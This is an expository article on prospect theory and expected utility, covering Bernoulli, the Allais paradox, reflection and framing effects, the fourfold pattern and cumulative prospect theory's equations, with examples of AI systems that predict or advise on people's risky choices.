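# Prospect-theory effects in risky choice and the design of human-AI decision systems

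## Gambles, expected utility and the meaning of risk aversion

Prospect theory describes how people choose when they know the possible outcomes and the odds but not which outcome will happen. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979, and Tversky and Kahneman (1992) revised it. They proposed that people judge outcomes as gains and losses from a starting level, not as amounts of total wealth, and do not weight outcomes strictly by their probabilities. The older theory, expected utility, dates to 1738, and economists long used it both to describe choices and to judge which are sensible. The disagreement between the two theories now also matters to people who build AI systems that predict risky choices or advise on them.

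Suppose an investor holds shares in a failing company and asks an AI system what to do. If she sells today, she loses $9,000 for certain. If she holds, there is a 95% chance that she loses $10,000 and a 5% chance that the price recovers and she loses nothing. Holding costs $9,500 on average, $500 more than selling, so the system recommends selling, but she decides to hold.

A system that expects people to pick the option with the better average would have predicted a sale, and any plan that relied on the sale fails. Her choice to hold is unsurprising under prospect theory, because people who avoid risk when they stand to gain often accept it to escape a sure loss. A noisy-rational model, which allows for random error, still predicts that people choose the option with the higher expected reward more often. More error moves the predicted split between sellers and holders closer to even but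 never produces a majority of holders.

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) point out in *When Humans Aren't Optimal* that some robots model their human partners as always optimal and others as noisily rational. Yet people offered $100 for certain or an 80% chance of $130 tend to take the $100, although the gamble pays $104 on average. Kwon and colleagues had robots use the 1992 version of prospect theory instead, which predicted such suboptimal choices more accurately in their user studies.

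The investor is making an AI-assisted decision, in which an AI system recommends and a person decides. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) distinguishes this arrangement from others in which the AI system acts as a peer, or makes the decision itself under human supervision. The person often makes the final decision even where the algorithm performs better. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) attributes this to regulations and ethical principles that hold humans accountable for consequential choices. A recommendation therefore changes outcomes only to the extent that people act on it. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) measured this extent by asking 400 employed adults in South Korea to choose a pension portfolio, then showing them an AI-generated recommendation and letting them revise their choice. Each participant saw either a conservative or an aggressive recommendation,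 selected at random. The experimenters placed each portfolio on a scale from 0 (the conservative advice) to 1 (the aggressive advice) to measure how much of the difference in advice carried over to the final choices.

### Expected value and the certainty equivalent

A prospect is an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. "Gamble" and "lottery" mean the same thing. Take a 95% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. Its expected value is the sum of the outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

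0.95 × $100 + 0.05 × $0 = $95.

Nobody who plays once receives $95. It is the average over many plays.

A person's certainty equivalent for a gamble is the sure amount that she finds exactly as good as the gamble. Suppose the gamble has an expected value of $95. If the least she would accept in place of it is $80, her certainty equivalent is $80. That is below the expected value, so she is risk averse about this gamble. If her certainty equivalent were $97, she would be risk seeking, and if it were $95, she would be risk neutral.

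A 95% chance of losing $100 has an expected value of −$95. A person who would pay at most $85 to be rid of it has a certainty equivalent of −$85, which is higher (less negative) than −$95, so she is risk seeking. The investor who turned down a sure loss of $9,000 in favor of a prospect with an expected value of −$9,500 is also risk seeking by this definition. The terms describe how a person values a particular prospect, not her temperament, so the same person can be risk averse about one gamble and risk seeking about another.

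### Bernoulli's utility of wealth

Blaise Pascal, Pierre de Fermat and the other mathematicians who developed probability theory in the seventeenth century assumed that a gamble is as attractive as its expected value (Machina, 1990, *Choice Under Uncertainty*). The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli rejected that rule in a Latin paper of 1738, later translated into English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954). He imagined a very poor man who comes by a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing, which gives it an expected value of 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thought the poor man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. If both are right, a rule that considers only the ticket's possible payoffs and their odds cannot determine its value for everyone.

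Bernoulli's remedy was to average the utility of money, meaning its usefulness, instead of the money itself. He assumed that a small gain adds utility in proportion to its size and in inverse proportion to the person's existing wealth. If x is wealth, y is utility and b is a constant, this assumption is dy = b dx/x. Integrating from an initial wealth a gives y = b log(x/a), a curve that always rises but gets flatter. The expected utility of a prospect is the sum of the utilities of its possible final wealth levels, each multiplied by its probability. Under the theory, people choose the prospect with the highest expected utility.

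The flattening of the utility curve is enough to produce risk aversion. In one of Bernoulli's examples, two players own 100 ducats each and stake 50 on a fair toss. Each will end with either 50 or 150 ducats, an average of 100. On the logarithmic curve, that prospect is worth only √(50 × 150), or about 87 ducats for sure, because losing 50 ducats takes away more utility than winning 50 adds. Each player therefore gives up about 13 ducats of value by agreeing to a fair game. A player with 200 ducats who makes the same bet gives up only a little over 6. Anyone whose utility curve is concave, meaning that it bends downward like Bernoulli's, would rather have a gamble's expected value for certain than the gamble, even if the curve is not logarithmic, while anyone with a convex curve prefers the gamble.

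Bernoulli also used the curve to explain insurance. A Petersburg merchant has goods worth 10,000 rubles at sea, in a season when five ships in a hundred are lost. Insurance costs 800 rubles and the average loss is 500, so a merchant who looked only at expected value would refuse it. With logarithmic utility, he should buy it if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles, and an insurer worth more than about 14,243 rubles should sell it. Both would then gain from the contract, even though it only transfers risk between them.

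Bernoulli's cousin Nicolas posed the puzzle that prompted the paper. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize is one ducat if that happens on the first toss, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. Every possible toss adds half a ducat to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. Yet Nicolas thought any reasonable man would sell his chance for twenty ducats. With logarithmic utility, the game is worth about three ducats to someone who owns ten and about six to someone who owns a thousand.

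The curve explains much less risk aversion when stakes are small. A person with $1,000 and logarithmic utility values a 95% chance of $100 at $94.77, barely under its expected value of $95. Even a person with only $10 values it at about $87.57. Bernoulli himself remarked that the old rule of using expected value stays approximately valid for games of little importance. Someone who would accept $80 instead of the gamble is more risk averse than his curve allows. A more sharply bent curve could give a value of $80, but it would have to bend noticeably over a $100 change in total wealth.

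The theory also fails to predict the investor's choice. If she would have $100,000 after the shares fully recovered, logarithmic utility makes holding them as bad as a sure loss of about $9,525, which is more than the expected loss from holding. Every concave utility curve favors selling. An AI system that switched from expected value to Bernoulli's utility would still wrongly predict that she sells, and with more confidence.

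### Lottery tickets and insurance

Many people insure their houses and also buy lottery tickets. The insurance premium exceeds the average loss it covers, so buying insurance is risk averse. The ticket costs more than it pays on average, so buying it is risk seeking. A utility curve that is concave everywhere can explain why people buy the insurance, but it implies that they would not buy the ticket.

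The economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1948 that the utility curve changes shape. In Machina's summary, it is concave at low levels of wealth and convex at high ones, so a person can insure against becoming poor while gambling on becoming rich. The problem is that the curve bends at fixed amounts of wealth. As a person grows richer, she moves along the curve, and somewhere on the convex stretch she should welcome large fair bets with her savings.

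Expected utility can explain why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets in other ways. *A Note on the Joint Occurrence of Insurance and Gambling* (2008) derives a utility curve of the Friedman–Savage kind from indivisible purchases, such as a vacation home or retirement. In its model, a lottery win lets the buyer afford such a purchase, and the very poor and the very rich do not gamble. One could also add a small pleasure in gambling to the expected-utility model. So buying both does not refute expected utility, but a single concave utility curve over final wealth cannot explain it without a further assumption.

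In 1952 Harry Markowitz, then a doctoral student whom Friedman helped supervise, moved the utility curve's change of curvature to the person's customary level of wealth and made utility depend on departures from that level. This level is a reference point, from which a person counts outcomes as gains or losses. Because the bends in the curve move with it, the same person can buy both lottery tickets and insurance whether she is rich or poor. According to the Oxford Mathematical Institute's abstract of a talk on his paper, Markowitz also bounded utility above and below.

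Markowitz's evidence was slight. INFORMS's *Markowitz* (2024) relates that he had put questions informally to middle-income colleagues. Scholten and Read report in *Anomalies to Markowitz's Hypothesis and a Prospect-Theoretical Interpretation* that his respondents preferred a one-in-ten chance of $1 to a sure 10 cents, but a sure $1 million to a one-in-ten chance of $10 million. For losses, they preferred losing 10 cents for sure to a one-in-ten chance of losing $1, but a one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million to losing $1 million for sure. The two options in each pair have the same expected value, so attitudes to risk changed with the size of the stake and with whether it was a gain or a loss. When Scholten and Read tested the pattern systematically, most people showed it for gains. For losses, participants fell into five groups, including people who avoided risk at every stake, people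 who sought it at every stake, and people with no definite pattern.

*Maps of Bounded Rationality* (Kahneman, 2003) gives stronger evidence for a reference point than that survey does. It describes a gamble with an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100. Few people want it, and nobody changes their mind when they imagine being $100 poorer. But most people do gamble when the alternative is a sure loss of $100 and the gamble offers an even chance of winning $50 or losing $200. Someone who is $100 poorer and considers the first gamble will end up $100 below her original wealth if she refuses, and either $50 above it or $200 below it if she accepts. The second problem has the same final outcomes, so no utility function of final wealth can favor refusing in one case and gambling in the other. This reversal is the evidence for a reference point. The second choice alone doesn't show risk seeking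 in the strict sense, because the gamble has a higher expected value than the sure loss (−$75 against −$100). Kahneman calls the assumption that people care only about final states "Bernoulli's error".

### The Allais paradox

Markowitz changed what utility depends on, but he still multiplied each utility by its plain probability. The French economist Maurice Allais attacked that step. Allais (1953), in *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque*, criticized the axioms of what he called the American school, and a pair of choices has carried his name ever since. The dollar version is easiest to follow as a draw from a hundred tickets:

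| Option | 89 tickets pay | 1 ticket pays | 10 tickets pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 1B | $1 million | nothing | $5 million |
| 2A | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2B | nothing | nothing | $5 million |

The most common answers are 1A over 1B and 2B over 2A. If u is the utility of a prize and the utility of nothing is zero, choosing 1A implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and choosing 2B implies the opposite. No utility curve satisfies both. Measuring prizes as gains from a fixed reference point leads to the same two inequalities. Prospect theory avoids the contradiction by replacing stated probabilities with decision weights.

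The choices violate the independence axiom, which requires that a preference between two prospects stay the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. In the table, the 89 tickets pay the same in both options of a pair, so by the axiom they should not affect the choice, and without them the two pairs are identical.

Savage himself picked 1A and 2B when he first saw the problem, then concluded that he had made an error. But Machina cites three experiments in which subjects read arguments for and against the expected-utility answer, and none found a predominant shift toward it.

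### What people do, what they should do, and what to advise

Savage's first answers are evidence about the descriptive question of what people choose, while his correction addresses the normative question of what an ideal chooser would choose. Economists had often treated these as one question. Bernoulli wrote about what is sensible and assumed that sensible people behave that way. Kahneman and Tversky presented prospect theory as purely descriptive, so evidence that people follow it does not show that they ought to.

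The normative answer does not settle the prescriptive question of what advice would help a real person. Kahneman grants that judging outcomes by final wealth fits the common idea of a reasonable, long-term view, but he warns that considering only the long term may be "prescriptively sterile" because people live through the losses and regrets along the way. Nicolas Bernoulli raised a related doubt in 1732. He accepted his cousin's rule for a man weighing his own prospects, but thought the case was different when a third person, in the position of a judge, has to weigh them for somebody else.

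Whether the investor will hold her failing shares is a descriptive question, and an AI system can answer it correctly without approving of her choice. The advice to sell depends on the normative premise that she should choose the option with the better average outcome. She may understand this premise and still reject it. Whether the system should then repeat the advice, explain the arithmetic or suggest selling half the shares is a prescriptive question that depends partly on how she would feel about each result.

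## The reflection effect

A preference between two options shows the reflection effect if it reverses when every gain becomes a loss of the same size. For example, someone who prefers a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000 shows the effect if they would also choose an 80% chance of losing $4,000 over a sure loss of $3,000. In symbols, if prospect A pays x₁, x₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, its reflection −A pays −x₁, −x₂, … with the same probabilities. A person shows the effect if they prefer A to B but −B to −A.

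Kahneman and Tversky named the effect in their 1979 paper on prospect theory. They asked people to choose one prospect from each pair, and presented the same pairs again as losses. The money was hypothetical, and Laury and Holt (2005), in *Further Reflections on Prospect Theory*, note that the amounts, in Israeli pounds, were close to the median monthly income. In each row of the table, the riskier option has the larger amount.

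| Riskier option | Safer option | Respondents per version | Chose riskier option, gains | Chose riskier option, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 at 80% | 3,000 for sure | 95 | 20% | 92% |
| 6,000 at 45% | 3,000 at 90% | 66 | 14% | 92% |
| 4,000 at 20% | 3,000 at 25% | 95 | 65% | 42% |
| 6,000 at 0.1% | 3,000 at 0.2% | 66 | 73% | 30% |

The first row rules out a simple dislike of uncertainty as the explanation, since that would lead people to choose the sure option for both gains and losses. Most people chose a certain gain of 3,000 over a gamble with an expected gain of 3,200, but 92% chose a gamble with an expected loss of 3,200 over a certain loss of 3,000.

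In the last row, the majority took the long shot for gains and the safer option for losses. This is also a reflection effect, although the risk attitudes are the opposite of those in the first two rows. The term means only that preferences reverse between gains and losses. The direction of the reversal depends on the probabilities, so people do not always seek risk when they face losses.

### How the value function produces the effect

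Prospect theory's value function turns a gain or loss into subjective value. It is concave for gains and convex for losses, so each further dollar matters less the farther a person already is from the reference point. *The reflection effect*, a chapter of an online text on behavioral economics, gives an example in which the value of a gain is its square root and the value of a loss is minus the square root of its size. A sure gain of $10 is then worth 3.16, and an even chance of gaining $20 is worth half of 4.47, or 2.24, so the sure gain is better. If the same amounts are losses, the values are −3.16 and −2.24, so the gamble is better.

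Other curves with the same shape as the square root give the same result. As with utility curves over wealth, any concave curve favors a sure amount over a gamble with the same expected value, and any convex curve favors the gamble, as long as people weight outcomes roughly by their stated probabilities.

Kahneman and Tversky also tested the curve by offering a choice between a 25% chance of 6,000 and a gamble with a 25% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 2,000. Because every nonzero outcome has the same probability, the probability weights cancel in the 1979 version of the theory, and the choice depends only on whether v(6,000) exceeds v(4,000) + v(2,000). Of 68 respondents, 82% chose the option with the two smaller gains. When the amounts were losses, 70% of 64 respondents chose the option with the single large loss. Both results fit a curve that is concave for gains and convex for losses.

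Curvature alone doesn't explain all the choices. Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that value grows with the 0.88 power of the amount, a curve that bends much less than a square root. On that curve, an 80% chance of 4,000 has about 3% more value than a sure 3,000 if 80% counts as 80%. The theory can explain why most people took the sure gain only if 80% gets a weight below about 78%. Similarly, on the same curve, the investor with the failing shares holds them only if a 95% chance of losing $10,000 gets a weight below about 91%.

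Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people underweight moderate and large probabilities, which adds to the curve's effect, and overweight small ones, which works against it. Explaining the long shots in the table requires some such assumption, because with unweighted probabilities the curve makes a 0.2% chance of 3,000 more attractive than a 0.1% chance of 6,000, yet 73% of respondents chose the chance of 6,000.

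### Loss aversion

Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. It matters for mixed gambles, in which a person might gain or lose, such as an even chance to win or lose $50. Tversky and Kahneman represented it by multiplying the value of every loss by a number λ greater than 1.

When every outcome is a loss, λ multiplies the value of both options, so it doesn't affect which is better, as Laury and Holt show algebraically. Loss aversion therefore cannot explain why people gamble to avoid a sure loss. Schneider and Lopes (1985) argued in *Reflection in Preferences for Multioutcome Lotteries* that a steeper curve for losses would make some choices risk averse on both sides of the reference point. But making the curve steeper by a constant factor can't do this unless the curvature or the probability weights also differ between gains and losses.

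The evidence for loss aversion is mixed. In *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, Ert and Erev (2013) compare two ways of offering a gamble with an even chance to win $2,000 or lose $500. When researchers asked people whether they would play it, 45% said yes. When people could choose between the gamble and "$0 with certainty", 78% chose the gamble. Ert and Erev then ran a similar comparison with real money, using an even chance to win or lose 1,000 agoras (about $2.70). Only 32% agreed to play, but 49% chose the gamble over a certain zero. The reluctance to play also disappeared when the experimenters wrote the same stake as 10 sheqels.

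The reflection effect can appear where loss aversion has no role. In *Reflection for higher order risk preferences*, Bleichrodt and van Bruggen (2018) gave 122 people €15 each and had them choose between lotteries that could only add to this money or only reduce it. One choice per person determined their actual payment. Most choices were risk averse for gains and risk seeking for losses.

### The framing effect

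A framing effect occurs when describing the same outcomes differently changes people's choices. The standard example is Tversky and Kahneman's Asian disease problem of 1981, in which an outbreak is expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 respondents chose between a program that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain program. Another 155 respondents chose between a program under which 400 people would die and one with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the certain program, although the outcomes were the same as in the first version.

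Prospect theory explains this result with the same value function. When the outcomes are described as lives saved, people tend to count from 600 deaths, so each survivor is a gain. When they are described as deaths, people tend to count from zero, so each death is a loss. *The reflection effect* presents the disease problem as a demonstration of reflection for this reason. Strictly, though, reflection changes the outcomes themselves, since winning $3,000 and losing $3,000 leave a person with different amounts of money. The two versions of the disease problem also aren't exact mirror images. Reversing the signs in the first version would give a choice between 200 certain deaths and a one-third chance of 600 deaths, but the second version offers a choice between 400 certain deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600.

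Laury and Holt draw the same distinction for experiments with money. A researcher can offer people a choice between gains, or give them $20 first and then offer a choice between losses that leads to the same final amounts. Comparing the two choices tests framing, but it is less clear that it tests reflection, because the $20 gift may itself make people more willing to gamble.

Oliver (2018) uses "reflection effect" more broadly, to mean the whole fourfold pattern, in which people seek risk for unlikely gains and likely losses and avoid it for likely gains and unlikely losses. He found qualified support for this pattern when the outcomes were money. In *Reflecting on reflection* (2021), he describes those earlier tests as strongly supporting it when the outcomes were extra years of life. Evidence against the fourfold pattern need not count against reflection in the narrower sense, because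 a person's preferences can all reverse between gains and losses without following the directions the pattern predicts.

### Group majorities and individual people

Kahneman and Tversky's percentages describe groups, not individuals. According to Schneider and Lopes, one group answered the gain version of each problem and another answered the loss version, so nobody could observe whether an individual's preference reversed. If 60% of people choose the safe option for gains and 60% choose the risky option for losses, as few as 20% may switch from safe to risky, because 40% could choose the safe option both times and the other 40% could choose the risky option both times.

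Larger majorities leave less room for this. If the same people had answered both versions of the first problem in the table, at least 72% of them would have had to reverse to produce majorities of 80% and 92%. The minimum is 78% for the second problem but only 43% for the long shots. Hershey and Schoemaker made this point in 1980 and, according to Schneider and Lopes, showed that three of five problem pairs from 1979 did not imply a significant number of individual reversals.

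Hershey and Schoemaker then ran three experiments that compared a sure amount with a gamble of equal expected value. In the first two, neither groups nor individuals reversed consistently. In the third, more than 200 people answered three problems. The group reversed significantly on only one, but significantly more than half of the individuals reversed on each. Both results can hold because reversals in opposite directions cancel. If 30 people in 100 switch from the safe option to the gamble and 30 others switch the other way, 60% have reversed but the group percentages stay the same.

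The most common reversal in their experiments was from risk aversion for gains to risk seeking for losses, as prospect theory predicts for moderate and large probabilities. But it was just as common at the small probabilities that people supposedly overweight, where the theory allows the opposite reversal.

A group pattern may reveal very little about a particular person. Schneider and Lopes describe an experiment in which Payne, Laughhunn and Crum gave 128 managers a single pair of lotteries, once as gains and once as losses. In total, 62% chose the safer lottery for gains, and 59% chose the riskier one for losses, but only 33% did both. If the two choices had been unrelated, about 37% would have done both. Of the managers who chose the safer lottery for gains, about 53% chose the riskier one for losses, slightly less than the 59% among all managers.

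Laury and Holt gave people a menu of ten choices between a safer lottery, which paid $4.00 or $3.20, and a riskier one, which paid $7.70 or $0.20. The chance of the larger amount rose from one choice to the next, and a risk-neutral person would choose the safer lottery five times. The same people faced a second menu with all the payoffs changed to losses. With hypothetical money, 26% were risk averse for gains and risk seeking for losses, the most common combination. With real money, only 13% were, and the most common combination was risk aversion for both.

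People still took more risks with losses than with gains when the money was real. They chose the safer lottery 5.91 times on average for gains and 5.21 times for losses, but even for losses the average person was slightly risk-averse. Many people were close to risk-neutral, so the share showing reflection depends on how the researcher classifies them. When Laury and Holt classified every neutral person in the way most favorable to prospect theory, the share showing reflection with real money rose from 13% to 45%.

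To study individual differences, Schneider and Lopes recruited 60 students who had consistently chosen either the sure thing or the gamble in earlier questions about gains. The students then compared lotteries with 10 to 23 possible outcomes and an average of $100. Those selected as risk averse avoided risk in nearly all the gain lotteries but did not consistently seek it for losses. Their preferences reversed only when a pair included a sure thing or a lottery with a guaranteed minimum gain or loss. Those selected as risk seeking sought risk in all the loss lotteries but only sometimes for gains.

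Some of the missing reversals may be errors. When experimenters questioned the same people in two sessions, about half were risk averse for gains and risk seeking for losses, and 63% changed their answers between sessions. The experimenters then fitted a model that treats changed answers as random errors around a stable preference. Under that assumption, they estimated that 72% had an underlying preference that fit the reflection effect, while most of the others were risk averse for both gains and losses. *Prospect theory in multiple price list experiments* also reports that individuals' choices for gains mostly reflect for losses, though only partially. Reflection is a reasonable description of many people, but a person will reverse much less reliably than the 92% majorities of 1979 suggest.

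### Between the simple view and the fourfold pattern

Reflecting a gamble turns its gains into losses and also exchanges the probabilities of the better and worse outcomes. An 80% chance of winning €30 carries a 20% risk of the worse outcome, winning nothing. Its reflection, an 80% chance of losing €30, carries an 80% risk of the worse outcome. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre (2006), in *Reflections on gains and losses*, split a reflection into a translation, which turns gains into losses but keeps the risk of the worse outcome the same, and a switch, which exchanges the two probabilities.

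This separation matters because two popular readings of prospect theory make opposite predictions for small probabilities. In the simple gain-loss view, people avoid risk for gains and seek it for losses, whatever the odds. In the fourfold pattern, they seek risk for unlikely gains and avoid it for unlikely losses. Changing an unlikely gain to an unlikely loss should therefore increase gambling under the simple view but reduce it under the fourfold pattern. Changing a likely gain to a likely loss should increase gambling under both.

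Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre had students choose between a gamble and its expected value for seven stakes from €3 to €90. Each of four separate groups faced either an 80% or a 20% chance of either a gain or a loss. The money was real, and the students who faced losses had earned their money in a quiz several months earlier. The table shows the share of students who chose the gamble at four of the stakes.

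| Gamble | €3 | €12 | €30 | €90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of a gain | 57% | 29% | 5% | 5% |
| 80% chance of a loss | 91% | 71% | 47% | 37% |
| 20% chance of a gain | 92% | 79% | 46% | 17% |
| 20% chance of a loss | 86% | 62% | 29% | 33% |

When the chance of the gain or loss was 80%, people gambled much more often for losses than for gains, as both views predict. When it was 20%, there was no clear change in either direction. In Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre's statistical model, moving from gains to losses multiplied the odds of a safe choice by 0.011, and raising the risk of the worse outcome from 20% to 80% multiplied them by 0.012. Both effects make safe choices less likely when a likely gain becomes a likely loss. They nearly cancel when an unlikely gain becomes an unlikely loss, because the risk of the worse outcome then falls from 80% to 20%. Behavior was therefore about halfway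 between the two views.

Neither view accounts for the effect of the stake. Most people gambled for €3 and played safe for €90, for both gains and losses and at both probabilities. At 80%, the majority choice reversed between gains and losses at only one of the seven stakes, €12. At €30, the share who gambled rose from 5% for gains to 47% for losses, but most people still chose the safe option. Markowitz's colleagues also chose to gamble for small gains and play safe for large ones, but for losses they chose to gamble only when the stake was large.

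## The fourfold pattern and cumulative prospect theory

The fourfold pattern consists of four predictions about prospects with one possible gain or one possible loss, and otherwise no change.

| | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | Risk seeking: buying a lottery ticket | Risk aversion: buying insurance |
| Likely | Risk aversion: settling a strong lawsuit | Risk seeking: gambling to escape a likely loss |

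A plaintiff with a 95% chance of winning $100,000 in court who settles for $80,000 gives up $15,000 on average to avoid a small risk. The investor with the failing shares does the opposite by holding them. Prospect theory explains the two purchases in the top row by the extra weight people give to small probabilities, so it doesn't need a utility curve that bends at particular levels of wealth.

### How Tversky and Kahneman measured the pattern

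In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) tested the predictions on 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford. Each student attended three one-hour sessions and received a flat $25, so the gambles were hypothetical. On a typical trial, a computer displayed a prospect, its expected value and seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the prospect and each sure amount. The computer then offered seven more amounts, closer to the point where the student had switched. Tversky and Kahneman took the midpoint between the lowest amount the student accepted and the highest she rejected as her certainty equivalent.

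The students valued 28 prospects with gains and 28 with losses this way. The table shows how often their certainty equivalents implied each attitude to risk.

| Prospects | Risk seeking | Risk neutral | Risk averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains, probability 10% or less | 78% | 12% | 10% |
| Gains, probability 50% or more | 10% | 2% | 88% |
| Losses, probability 10% or less | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Losses, probability 50% or more | 87% | 7% | 6% |

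Twenty-two of the 25 students showed all four parts of the pattern. The other three mostly sought risk for unlikely losses, and one of them also avoided risk for unlikely gains.

Individual answers were noisy. When students valued the same prospects again in another session, the two sets of answers had an average correlation of only 0.55. Students who were more risk averse for gains tended to be more risk seeking for losses, but these correlations were weak. Tversky and Kahneman saw no conflict with the theory, which predicts the pattern within each person but does not require the people who are most risk averse for gains to be the most risk seeking for losses. They thought Hershey and Schoemaker had underestimated the pattern by overlooking this point and the unreliability of single answers.

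People still seek risk for unlikely gains when the money is real. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment in Beijing by Kachelmeier and Shehata, in which students could earn about three times their monthly income in one session. Even at the highest payoffs, the students on average valued a 5% chance of a prize at three times its expected value. But they showed little risk aversion for likely gains, which Tversky and Kahneman attribute to the use of selling prices instead of choices.

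### Why the weights became cumulative

In the original theory, which Kahneman and Tversky described in *Prospect Theory* (1979), people first edit the options into a simpler form and then evaluate them by multiplying the value of each outcome by a weight that depends on that outcome's own probability. This rule can make a plainly worse option look better.

Suppose ticket A offers a 10% chance of $100, while ticket B offers a 5% chance of $100 and a separate 5% chance of $99. A is better because the total chance of winning is the same, but B sometimes pays $1 less. But if people overweight small probabilities, two 5% chances can weigh more than one 10% chance. In the weighting function that Tversky and Kahneman later estimated, 5% has a weight of 0.132 and 10% has a weight of 0.186. Under the original rule, those weights would make B about 41% more valuable than A.

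An option is dominated if another is at least as good in every respect and better in some. The 1979 theory assumed that people notice obviously dominated options during editing and discard them. Some critics disliked this assumption, and the theory was also hard to extend to prospects with many outcomes. Tversky and Kahneman solved both problems in 1992 by applying the weighting function to cumulative probabilities, an idea John Quiggin had proposed ten years earlier. This is the main change in cumulative prospect theory (CPT).

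In CPT, the decision weight of a gain is the difference between two numbers:

w(chance of winning at least this amount) − w(chance of winning more).

For ticket B, the $100 prize still has a weight of 0.132. The $99 prize now has a weight of about 0.055, which is the weight of a 10% chance (0.186) minus the weight of a 5% chance (0.132). The weights of B's two prizes add up to the weight of A's single prize, so B is worth slightly less than A. Likewise, the weight of a loss is w(chance of losing at least this amount) minus w(chance of losing more).

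This change leaves CPT unable to explain why people sometimes choose dominated options when the dominance is hard to see. Ferro and Sornette (2020), in *Stochastic representation decision theory*, propose a model that can explain these choices. It represents deliberation as a random walk along several branches, one for each possible outcome. Likelier outcomes have shorter branches, the walk is drawn more strongly toward better outcomes, and a choice is made when the walk reaches the end of a branch. The model also produces the fourfold pattern, so the pattern alone is not evidence for CPT's particular formula. Oddly, the model also implies that a person offered two sure amounts would sometimes pick the smaller, and Ferro and Sornette exclude such choices from its scope.

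### The equations

CPT calculates the value of a prospect in three steps. The first turns each outcome x into a subjective value:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses.

The second turns probabilities into weights:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61 for gains and γ = 0.69 for losses.

The third uses the differences described above to calculate each outcome's decision weight, multiplies each value by its weight and adds the products. The numbers 0.88, 2.25, 0.61 and 0.69 are the medians of Tversky and Kahneman's separate estimates for the 25 students.

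If γ were 1, every weight would equal the stated probability. With a smaller γ, the function is shaped like an inverted S, rising steeply near 0, flattening in the middle and rising steeply again near 1. Raising a chance of winning from 0 to 5% adds 0.132 to its weight. Raising it from 50% to 55% adds only 0.026, while raising it from 95% to 100% adds 0.207. The large effect of making an impossible outcome possible is called the possibility effect, and that of making a likely outcome certain is called the certainty effect.

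Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated the certainty effect with 156 money managers, using bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. In one problem, 68% preferred $25,000 for certain to a bet that paid $25,000 if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more. A second problem was the same except that both options paid nothing if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points, and 77% preferred the bet with the $75,000 prize. In all, 53% of the managers gave this combination of answers, which violates the independence axiom. The small risk of getting nothing if the index rose by 30 to 35 points had more influence on their choices when the alternative was a certain gain.

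Tversky and Kahneman also illustrate the weights with a game played with one die. The player wins the number shown, in dollars, if it is even and loses that amount if it is odd. Each number has a probability of 0.167, but with the 1992 medians the best outcome, winning $6, has a weight of 0.239, and the worst, losing $5, has a weight of 0.231. The four outcomes in between have weights of only 0.08 to 0.12. CPT therefore gives extra weight to extreme outcomes, not to every unlikely outcome. The gains contribute 1.64 to the game's value and the losses −3.08, so the player should refuse, although the game pays 50 cents on average. The refusal is due to loss aversion, because without the factor of 2.25 the losses would contribute only −1.37 and the player would accept.

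### The four cases in numbers

For a prospect with only one gain, the decision weight is simply w(p). The certainty equivalent c has the same value as the prospect, so

c^0.88 = w(p) × x^0.88, which gives c = x × w(p)^(1/0.88).

A 5% probability of winning $100 has a decision weight of 0.132, and 0.132^(1/0.88) is about 0.10, so the gamble is worth about $10. For losses, the loss-aversion factor of 2.25 multiplies the value of both the gamble and the sure loss, so it cancels, and loss aversion doesn't affect any of the four predictions.

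The table gives the results for $100, together with the median certainty equivalents of the 25 students. The last two columns show what the certainty equivalents would be if only one of the two functions applied.

| Prospect | Expected value | CPT prediction | Students' median | Value function only | Weighting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of gaining $100 | $5 | $10.0 | $14 | $3.3 | $13.2 |
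| 95% chance of gaining $100 | $95 | $76.9 | $78 | $94.3 | $79.3 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8.3 | −$8 | −$3.3 | −$11.1 |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$83.1 | −$84 | −$94.3 | −$85.0 |

The predictions are close to the medians except for the unlikely gain, which the students valued even more highly than the formula predicts. The same arithmetic explains the opening examples. The plaintiff's 95% chance of $100,000 is worth about $76,900 to her, so she accepts $80,000. The investor's 95% chance of losing $10,000 is as bad to her as a sure loss of about $8,310, so she prefers the gamble to a sure loss of $9,000.

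The lottery ticket is less straightforward because the buyer has to pay for it. Scholten and Read point out that loss aversion makes a gamble less attractive when people count its price as a separate loss. With the 1992 medians, someone who counts this way would pay at most about $4 for a 5% chance of $100, which is less than its expected value of $5. The same person would be risk seeking if she were choosing between the ticket and a sure gain.

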